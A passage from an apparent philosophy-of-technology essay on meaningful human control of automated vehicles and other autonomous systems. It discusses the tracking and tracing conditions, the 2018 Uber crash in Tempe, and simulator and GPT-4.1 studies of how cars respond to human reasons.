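One could reply that people who share an aim can still have reasons to do different things. The child's life was a reason for the passenger to press the emergency stop, for an engineer to correct the detector, and for the council to lower the speed limit. Unlike them, a man asleep in another country had no reason to act, because he could not have protected the child.

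Utilitarians can also explain why roles matter. Swimmers are safer if one lifeguard watches each stretch of a beach than if everybody is expected to watch everyone else, so it makes sense to give one person the job and to blame her if she neglects it. Robert Goodin explained special duties in a similar way in 1988. A car company can likewise make one team responsible for pedestrian detection.

A utilitarian can assign responsibility from what people knew, what they were able to do and what their roles were. The tracking condition does not assign it, because the car's failure to brake is the same whoever had the job of preventing it. To find out whether the engineer could have corrected the detector, an investigator has to look at her job, her access to the software and her understanding of it, which are mostly matters for the tracing condition.

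Tracking can still narrow the search for a responsible person. Suppose tests show that the car brakes for people on foot but not for people in wheelchairs. This suggests that the investigator should talk to whoever chose the detector's training images, not to the passenger. If the car detects everyone but stops too late on wet roads, she should start with the people who designed the brakes. Even if every reason involved is agent-neutral, the test results help her decide where to look because they show which reason the car failed to respond to.

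The argument therefore depends on what it means for tracking to play an "important role". If tracking must identify the responsible person by itself, Veluwenkamp is right that it cannot do so when the reasons are agent-neutral. But Calvert and colleagues did not rely on tracking alone when they held John responsible. If tracking need only help identify the responsible person, defenders claim that it does, and a utilitarian can agree with them. The argument succeeds against anyone who thinks a person is responsible simply because the system tracks *her* normative reasons.

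### Three ways out

One of the three responses Veluwenkamp considers for defenders of the framework is to deny that all reasons are agent-neutral. He thinks this would make the framework harder to accept, because it would then conflict with many moral theories, and many people outside philosophy also accept some form of consequentialism. He admits that some participants in the debate may not mind, since they already write as if reasons were agent-relative.

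Another problem, which he does not mention, is that agent-relative reasons do not always single out one person. Suppose each person has an agent-relative reason not to kill, and a car kills a pedestrian. To say whose reason the car failed to respond to, an investigator must already know whether the passenger, the operator or the manufacturer killed him, which is close to what she is trying to find out. Reasons based on particular relationships are more useful. If an AI agent turns away a professor's students, it has failed to respond to the professor's reason to make time for them. This response therefore suits personal assistants better than cars that injure strangers.

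Defenders of the framework could instead require systems to track motivating reasons. These are mental states, so each belongs to somebody, whichever moral theory is correct. But the framework could then no longer draw support from theories of individual responsibility, which on Veluwenkamp's reading concern normative reasons, so its defenders would have to justify it in some other way.

This response has the clear advantage that an investigator can ask what a car would have done if the passenger had wanted something different and everyone else's wishes had stayed the same. She cannot ask this about an agent-neutral reason such as the child's life, because it cannot stop being a reason for the passenger while remaining one for the designer.

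Veluwenkamp says that motivating reasons are agent-relative by definition, but this is true only in the sense that somebody has them. Nagel's distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons concerns whether a reason refers to the person who has it. A passenger, an engineer and a transport minister may each want fewer people to die on the roads, and this wish does not refer to any of them. If a car brakes for a child, it does what all three want. An investigator would have to vary their wishes one at a time to find out whose had any influence on the car.

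Veluwenkamp considers it most plausible to leave responsibility to the tracing condition alone. Systems would still have to track the relevant normative reasons, but these could be agent-neutral, and nobody would need to decide whose they were. People would be responsible if the system's actions traced back to them. He can then keep the normative reading without requiring designers to reject utilitarianism. Denying that all reasons are agent-neutral would rule out utilitarianism, and tracking motivating reasons would mean giving up the normative reading.

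However, defenders of tracking would lose something by accepting Veluwenkamp's proposal. He himself finds it attractive that tracking can connect a person to a machine's action without a direct causal link between them, but under his proposal this connection no longer makes the person responsible.

If tracing alone determines responsibility, it is also harder to explain why tracking is part of *control*. The commander who knowingly used a crude weapon is then responsible for what it did, even though it did not respond to any reason to spare people. Since meaningful human control is the kind of control that makes people responsible, she seems to have had it. Tracking would then be something a good weapon needs but human control does not require. Veluwenkamp could accept this, since he wants designers to build systems that respond to normative reasons anyway. But "meaningful human control"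 would then combine two separate demands, that the machine behave well and that someone be responsible for what it does.

### The man at the window

The idea that a system is under the control of the people whose reasons it tracks faces two further difficulties. Neither is Veluwenkamp's, and both rest on invented cases.

A retired man watches delivery robots from his window. He wants them to wait for pedestrians, and they always do. He has no connection with the company that runs them and has never told anyone what he wants. The robots' behaviour matches his wishes, but he has no control over them.

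A defender can answer that matching someone's reasons is not the same as tracking them. The robots track his reasons only if they would behave differently if he wanted something different, and they would not. Calvert and colleagues make a related point about the drivers who grabbed the wheel in time. Each lorry did what its driver wanted on that occasion, but this is little evidence of how it would respond on others.

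The case is harder if the man's wishes change along with the robots' behaviour. Suppose that each morning the council publishes a list of streets where schools are holding events, and the robots avoid those streets. The man reads the same list and wants the robots to avoid exactly the streets on it. If he had wanted them to avoid a different street, it would have been because that street was on the list, so the robots would have avoided it too. Their behaviour now seems to depend on his wishes, as the conditionals borrowed from Nozick require, although he still has no influence on the robots.

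The solution is to suppose that his wish changes while the list stays the same. The robots would then follow their usual route, so they do not track his reasons. David Lewis thought that people normally interpret conditionals this way, without reasoning back from a change to its possible causes.

On this interpretation, a system can track a person's wishes only if those wishes have some causal influence on it. Calvert and colleagues write that a car could remain under someone's meaningful human control "in the absence of any form of direct causal intervention". Their claim can still be true if the influence is indirect. For example, a passenger who entered her destination yesterday influences where the car goes today, even if she never touches the wheel.

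The solution works for wishes but not for agent-neutral reasons. The man has the same reason to protect pedestrians as the company has, and nobody can change his reason without changing the company's. If the robots respond to the company's reason, they respond equally to his. The tracing condition therefore has to exclude him, and it does, because he had no part in designing or using the robots.

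### The speed limit

A passenger who is late for a flight tells her car to drive at 130 kilometres an hour, but the car keeps to the legal limit of 100. Like John's car at the scene of the accident, it follows the law rather than the wishes of the person inside. The legislators who set the limit influence the car, unlike the man at the window, because it would go faster if they raised the limit.

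Suppose the passenger is smuggling stolen paintings out of the country. The car followed the legislators' reasons whenever these conflicted with hers. If responsibility depended on whose reasons the car tracked, the legislators would seem at least as responsible for the journey as she is, but nobody would blame them for the smuggling.

The tracing condition excuses legislators who have no idea how the car works, but not all legislators. The minister who drafted the rule may have trained as an engineer, know exactly how cars apply the limit, and accept that people can blame her for its effects. She then seems to meet the tracing condition as well, so using tracing alone to decide who is responsible does not remove the difficulty.

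Excusing legislators altogether would be the wrong response. Kozlovski leaves open who should be held responsible for Elaine Herzberg's death, and lists the legislators who approved the car's use on public roads among the candidates. If the limit prevented a car from accelerating out of the way of a falling tree, people could reasonably ask the minister why she had made no exception for emergencies.

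A better response is to ask about each feature of the journey separately. The journey would not have happened if the passenger had wanted to stay at home, and it would have been faster if the legislators had chosen a higher limit. The minister may have to answer for the speed, but the paintings would have been in the car at any speed. The passenger has to answer for the smuggling, even though the car did not drive at the speed she wanted.

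This does not settle cases in which several features contribute to the same harm. If the car kills a cyclist at 100 kilometres an hour, both the passenger's plan and the legislators' speed limit made a difference. The collision would not have happened if the passenger had stayed at home, and the cyclist might have survived if the limit had been 80. But there is usually nothing wrong with driving to an airport, whereas allowing cars to drive at 100 on a road full of cyclists may be reckless.

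## What driving systems show about tracking in practice

To apply the tracking condition to a vehicle, somebody has to decide whose reasons to look for and how to tell whether the vehicle responded to them. Calvert and colleagues could stipulate the answers for John's lorry convoy because they had invented it. They asked whose plans the lorries followed, so they focused on John and the drivers behind him. If they had looked for the company's objective instead, they might have asked why the manufacturer built lorries that could not compare the leader's route with the delivery address.

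After a real crash, investigators have to reconstruct what people wanted from records and interviews.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, with an Uber employee behind the wheel to supervise it. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact.

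| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
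| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; began a one-second delay before any emergency action |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded a warning and began to slow down |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people who cross a road away from a marked crossing. Its prediction of where she would go also depended on how it labelled her. It predicted that a moving vehicle or bicycle would stay in its lane, but treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the positions it had recorded under the old one, so it could not detect that she had been walking steadily towards the car's lane.

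Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard or swerve. The delay gave the software time to check the danger and the operator time to take over, but no warning sounded until the delay ended. The software would then brake hard only if this could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, the car would sound the warning and slow gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, and its system avoided the collision in 17.

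The operator had been looking at her phone for much of the trip. She looked back at the road about a second before the impact, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before it, and braked afterwards. The Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, and listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight as further factors.

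### Four readings of the same seconds

The car that hit Herzberg carried out several people's intentions, though nobody intended the collision. The software drove, as the operator intended, and waited a second before emergency braking, as Uber's engineers intended. It also gave up control when the operator took the wheel. But the car failed to carry out the general plan that all of them presumably shared, to finish the drive without hurting anyone. As in the Tesla crash of 2016, the view that systems should track intentions and plans draws attention to the handover between person and machine. Uber relied on the operator to notice danger, but the car did not check whether she was watching.

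On the objective reading, the delay partly succeeded. Uber wanted a car that did not brake for plastic bags, and unnecessary hard braking can cause a rear-end crash. The software served this objective but sacrificed a more important one.

On Veluwenkamp's reading, a person walking into the car's lane was a decisive reason not to continue at the same speed, so the car failed the amended condition. The software had not identified her, but that was no excuse. It had evidence of something ahead for more than five seconds, and the car had reason to slow down whether that was a pedestrian, a bicycle or another vehicle. The software failed because of how it used this evidence, especially when it discarded her earlier positions.

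A pluralist would ask which considerations were relevant on that road at that time. The risk of a false alarm was one of them, so Uber's mistake was to give it too much weight. Uber also in effect made pedestrians outside crosswalks irrelevant to the software's predictions, which is harder to defend because the danger to them was a normative reason to include them.

The car behaved wrongly on all four readings, but each suggests a different repair. Someone who wants systems to track intentions and plans would monitor the operator, while someone who looks at objectives would put safety ahead of avoiding false alarms and shorten the delay. Veluwenkamp's reading suggests keeping a record of an object's movements however the software labels it, and a pluralist would make the software allow for people who cross the road where there is no crossing. Uber made all these kinds of changes after the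 crash. It told the Board that its revised software would have begun to brake about four seconds before the impact.

### A procedure for finding who has control

Several of Uber's weaknesses were visible before the crash, and a good checklist might have caught them. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, offers a procedure meant for any autonomous system. He derives nine principles from work on weapons, cars and healthcare and from related ideas such as certification. Two of them are the tracking and tracing conditions. The others are:

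- to distinguish people close to the system's operation from those further away;
- to consider the whole system, including its parts and how they interact;
- to use meaningful human control both to design systems and to evaluate them;
- to keep improving the system and the people who operate it;
- to involve a broad range of those affected;
- to make clear how people and machines share the work;
- to provide back-ups.

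Calvert notes that back-ups were not part of the existing theory. He groups the principles into a procedure with five parts:

1. Identify the parts of the system, from the machine and its user to designers, trainers, regulators and society.
2. Find out who or what can control the machine directly, and how well.
3. Find out who can influence it from further away, for instance by changing its design or the law.
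4. Follow the chain of control from these people to the machine, checking their knowledge, their abilities and the available back-ups.
5. Check that the machine responds to human reasons and intentions.

Anyone following these steps at Uber would have had to record that Volvo's emergency braking was off and that Uber had recently gone from two operators per car to one. They would also have had to ask what the state of Arizona was checking.

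Calvert recommends adapting the procedure to a field by first matching it to the field's laws and other constraints, then deciding where people must be able to intervene, and finally testing the result with those involved. In his healthcare example, a hospital would specify who is ultimately responsible for a diagnosis made with AI. A doctor would approve each diagnosis before treatment, and the software would alert her when its confidence was low. Doctors, regulators and patient groups would then help revise the arrangement.

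The fifth part is the least developed. Calvert describes tracking as a response to "human (moral) reasons and intentions to act", so he does not choose between the normative and the intention readings. He says the reasons will come from people both near the system and far from it, and that designers must define and validate them for each system. His paper does not cover the technical side of responding to them. His procedure would therefore have helped Uber find the people who should discuss the one-second delay, but those people could not have used it to determine whether a second was too long.

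Calvert expects users to get better at exerting control as they gain experience, because they come to understand the machine and their own role. This assumption also looks doubtful after Tempe, since experience can have the opposite effect when a machine works well most of the time. The Board found that Uber had done too little about *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a system that seems reliable.

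### Whether drivers feel understood

Researchers can study supervision in a simulator without waiting for a crash. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) gave 24 drivers aged 23 to 36 a virtual reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. The simulated car kept to 50 kilometres an hour, and the drivers could only steer. They had to overtake slower vehicles on a winding country road with oncoming traffic.

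Each driver completed one trial without automation and eight with it. In every automated trial, the software at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent the collision. Half of these trials used *haptic shared control*, in which the driver and software turned the wheel together, so the driver could feel the software's steering. The other half used *traded control*, in which the software stopped steering when the driver pushed hard enough, and gradually resumed after the driver had stopped pushing for a second.

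Drivers reacted faster and stayed further from a collision with shared control than with traded control, as the researchers had predicted. The reaction times may not be directly comparable, however, because the study defined the start of a reaction differently in the two modes. With shared control, a reaction started when the driver and software began to pull against each other, while with traded control the start depended on who had authority over the steering.

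After each automated trial, the drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including "I felt that the automated vehicle understood my intentions during the driving task". George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between five of these ratings and what the drivers did. The data confirmed only one. The more a driver and the software pulled against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood her. This link held after correction for testing 15 predictions. Contrary to another prediction, drivers who reacted more slowly felt more in control. The study found no evidence that drivers felt more responsible when they took over more often or moved the car further from the software's path.

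In this study, the reasons that matter are the driver's intentions, but the software followed a prerecorded path and did not adapt to any driver. George and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that careful tuning may make people feel understood even if the car cannot adapt to them. A manufacturer could therefore improve the ratings by making the wheel easier to turn. That might be an improvement, since it would help drivers intervene, but it would not make the software respond to their intentions.

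Testing that would require changing the drivers' intentions while keeping the road the same. An experimenter could ask some drivers to overtake a van and others to stay behind it, then check whether the software's own steering differed. In this study it would not have, but the driver and car together would have passed the test, because the driver could always turn the wheel. Uber also relied on the driver to correct the software. However, the simulator drivers knew that the software might fail, and each trial lasted less than two minutes. The researchers treat the results as preliminary evidence for their method. A longer drive in a car that rarely failed would be a harder test.

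### Giving each person's reasons a score

Overtaking a cyclist involves people outside the car. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) argues that tracking is a suitable basis for guidelines on such routine cases. An earlier study of Tesla users by Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), could not show how to handle conflicts because it considered two people with the same reason, safety.

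Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, simulate a situation in which people have conflicting wishes about what a car should do. The car is following a cyclist who rides at 5 kilometres an hour on a road where the markings forbid overtaking, and there is no oncoming traffic. The policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants enough space and does not want a car behind her for long. The car can stay behind or overtake with a small, medium or large gap.

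The simulation gives each of these four trajectories, *T*, a score:

S(T) = B × (w₁S₁(T) + w₂S₂(T) + w₃S₃(T))

S₁, S₂ and S₃ each measure, from 0 to 1, how well the trajectory serves one person's reason, averaged over the journey. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each person counts, and add up to 1. B is a balance factor that equals 1 if the weights are equal and falls to 0 if any weight is 0.

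With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Giving much more weight to the policymaker behind the traffic rule made staying behind the best option, while favouring the cyclist made overtaking with the large gap the best. Small changes in the weights sometimes abruptly changed which option scored best.

The scoring helps explain why a method meant to respect the cyclist's reasons chooses the closest pass. At any moment, a car one metre inside the cyclist's safety threshold reduces her score by the same proportion as a car that has followed her for one second too long. A close pass is also brief, so it has little effect on an average taken over the whole journey, even though a pleasant ride before and after doesn't make it less dangerous.

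The balance factor does not correct this. It depends on the weights and not on the trajectory, so for any given weights it multiplies all four scores by the same number. It can reduce the scores when somebody has a low weight, without changing which trajectory comes first. If somebody's weight is 0, every score is 0 and the method recommends nothing.

Suryana and colleagues treat a norm, an objective and a person's comfort all as reasons, as a pluralist would. They do not say which weights are right, and the designer has to decide how these reasons compare. They accept that a police officer may regard a traffic rule as something a driver either obeys or breaks. Their policymaker is more lenient, since a car a metre over the line still scores about 0.82 at that moment.

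In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, the controller looks for a new path when a score falls below 0.7. The driver's score did so after 11.5 seconds. A threshold of 0.5 would have kept the car behind the cyclist for longer, and the simulation gives no reason to prefer either threshold.

### Changing one consideration at a time

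A cleaner way to test tracking is to change a single consideration and record whether the decision changes. Suryana and colleagues' CARE-Drive study did this with three versions of GPT-4.1, which accepts images and text. The models received a similar scene with a cyclist and had to choose between overtaking and staying behind. Sometimes their instructions also included 13 kinds of reason taken from interviews with experts on automated vehicles, such as safety, rule compliance, efficiency and comfort, with avoiding physical harm always ranked first.

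Without these reasons, all three models stayed behind the cyclist in every run. With them, the largest model overtook in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when the researchers also told it to reason step by step or to compare the two options. The smallest model never overtook without such an instruction, and with one it overtook in at most 11 runs. The list of reasons clearly affected the decisions, but the models always received the whole list, so these runs do not show which reason made the difference.

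The researchers then chose the largest model and told it to compare the options. They varied the time an approaching car would take to reach the overtaking vehicle from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds, and the wait behind the cyclist between 12, 18 and 24 seconds. They also varied whether there was another car behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, and whether the model could explain itself at length or only in a few sentences. They ran each combination 30 times, for a total of 3,600 decisions.

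A statistical model fitted to these decisions predicts how often the car would overtake. The first row is the case with the least time before meeting the approaching car, nobody behind, no hurry, the shortest wait and no limit on the explanation. Each other row changes one of these conditions.

| Situation | Predicted rate of overtaking |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 12.4% |
| Most time before meeting the approaching car | 74.3% |
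| A car behind | 34.9% |
| A passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| The longest wait behind the cyclist | 11.9% |
| A short explanation | 0.2% |

The first change is desirable because a larger gap in the traffic makes overtaking safer. The passenger's hurry had the opposite effect to the one the researchers expected. Hurry should favour overtaking if it is relevant and make no difference if it is not, so the principle that being in a hurry is no excuse for breaking the law does not justify the model's response. The longer wait had no significant effect, although waiting affects both the driver's time and the cyclist's comfort.

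The model also rarely overtook when its explanation had to be brief. Length is not a reason for or against overtaking, so on the pluralist condition it should have made no difference. In an earlier check with unlimited explanations, the same model with the same instruction overtook in 77 per cent of runs when the road was clear, but in 93 per cent when a car was approaching 8.5 seconds away. A gap of that size may be safe, but it is hard to see how the approaching car could be a reason to overtake. Newer models, which were left out because of cost and access, may do better.

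Suryana and colleagues count the 93 per cent as agreement with the experts. But the experts' verdict, which they use as the correct answer, was that the car should overtake when the opposite lane is empty. They also selected the model and the instruction partly because the combination reproduced that verdict, so the model's agreement with the experts is not an independent finding. The changes in the model's decisions as the traffic changed are better evidence of tracking, because the researchers did not select the model for those changes.

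Most of the experts recommended crossing the line even though the law forbids it. By that standard, the models did badly when they stayed behind the cyclist in every run. A legislator who wants cars to obey road markings without exception would say they did well. Further runs could measure more precisely how often each model crosses the line, but whether it should cross depends on how much the rule matters when the road is clear.
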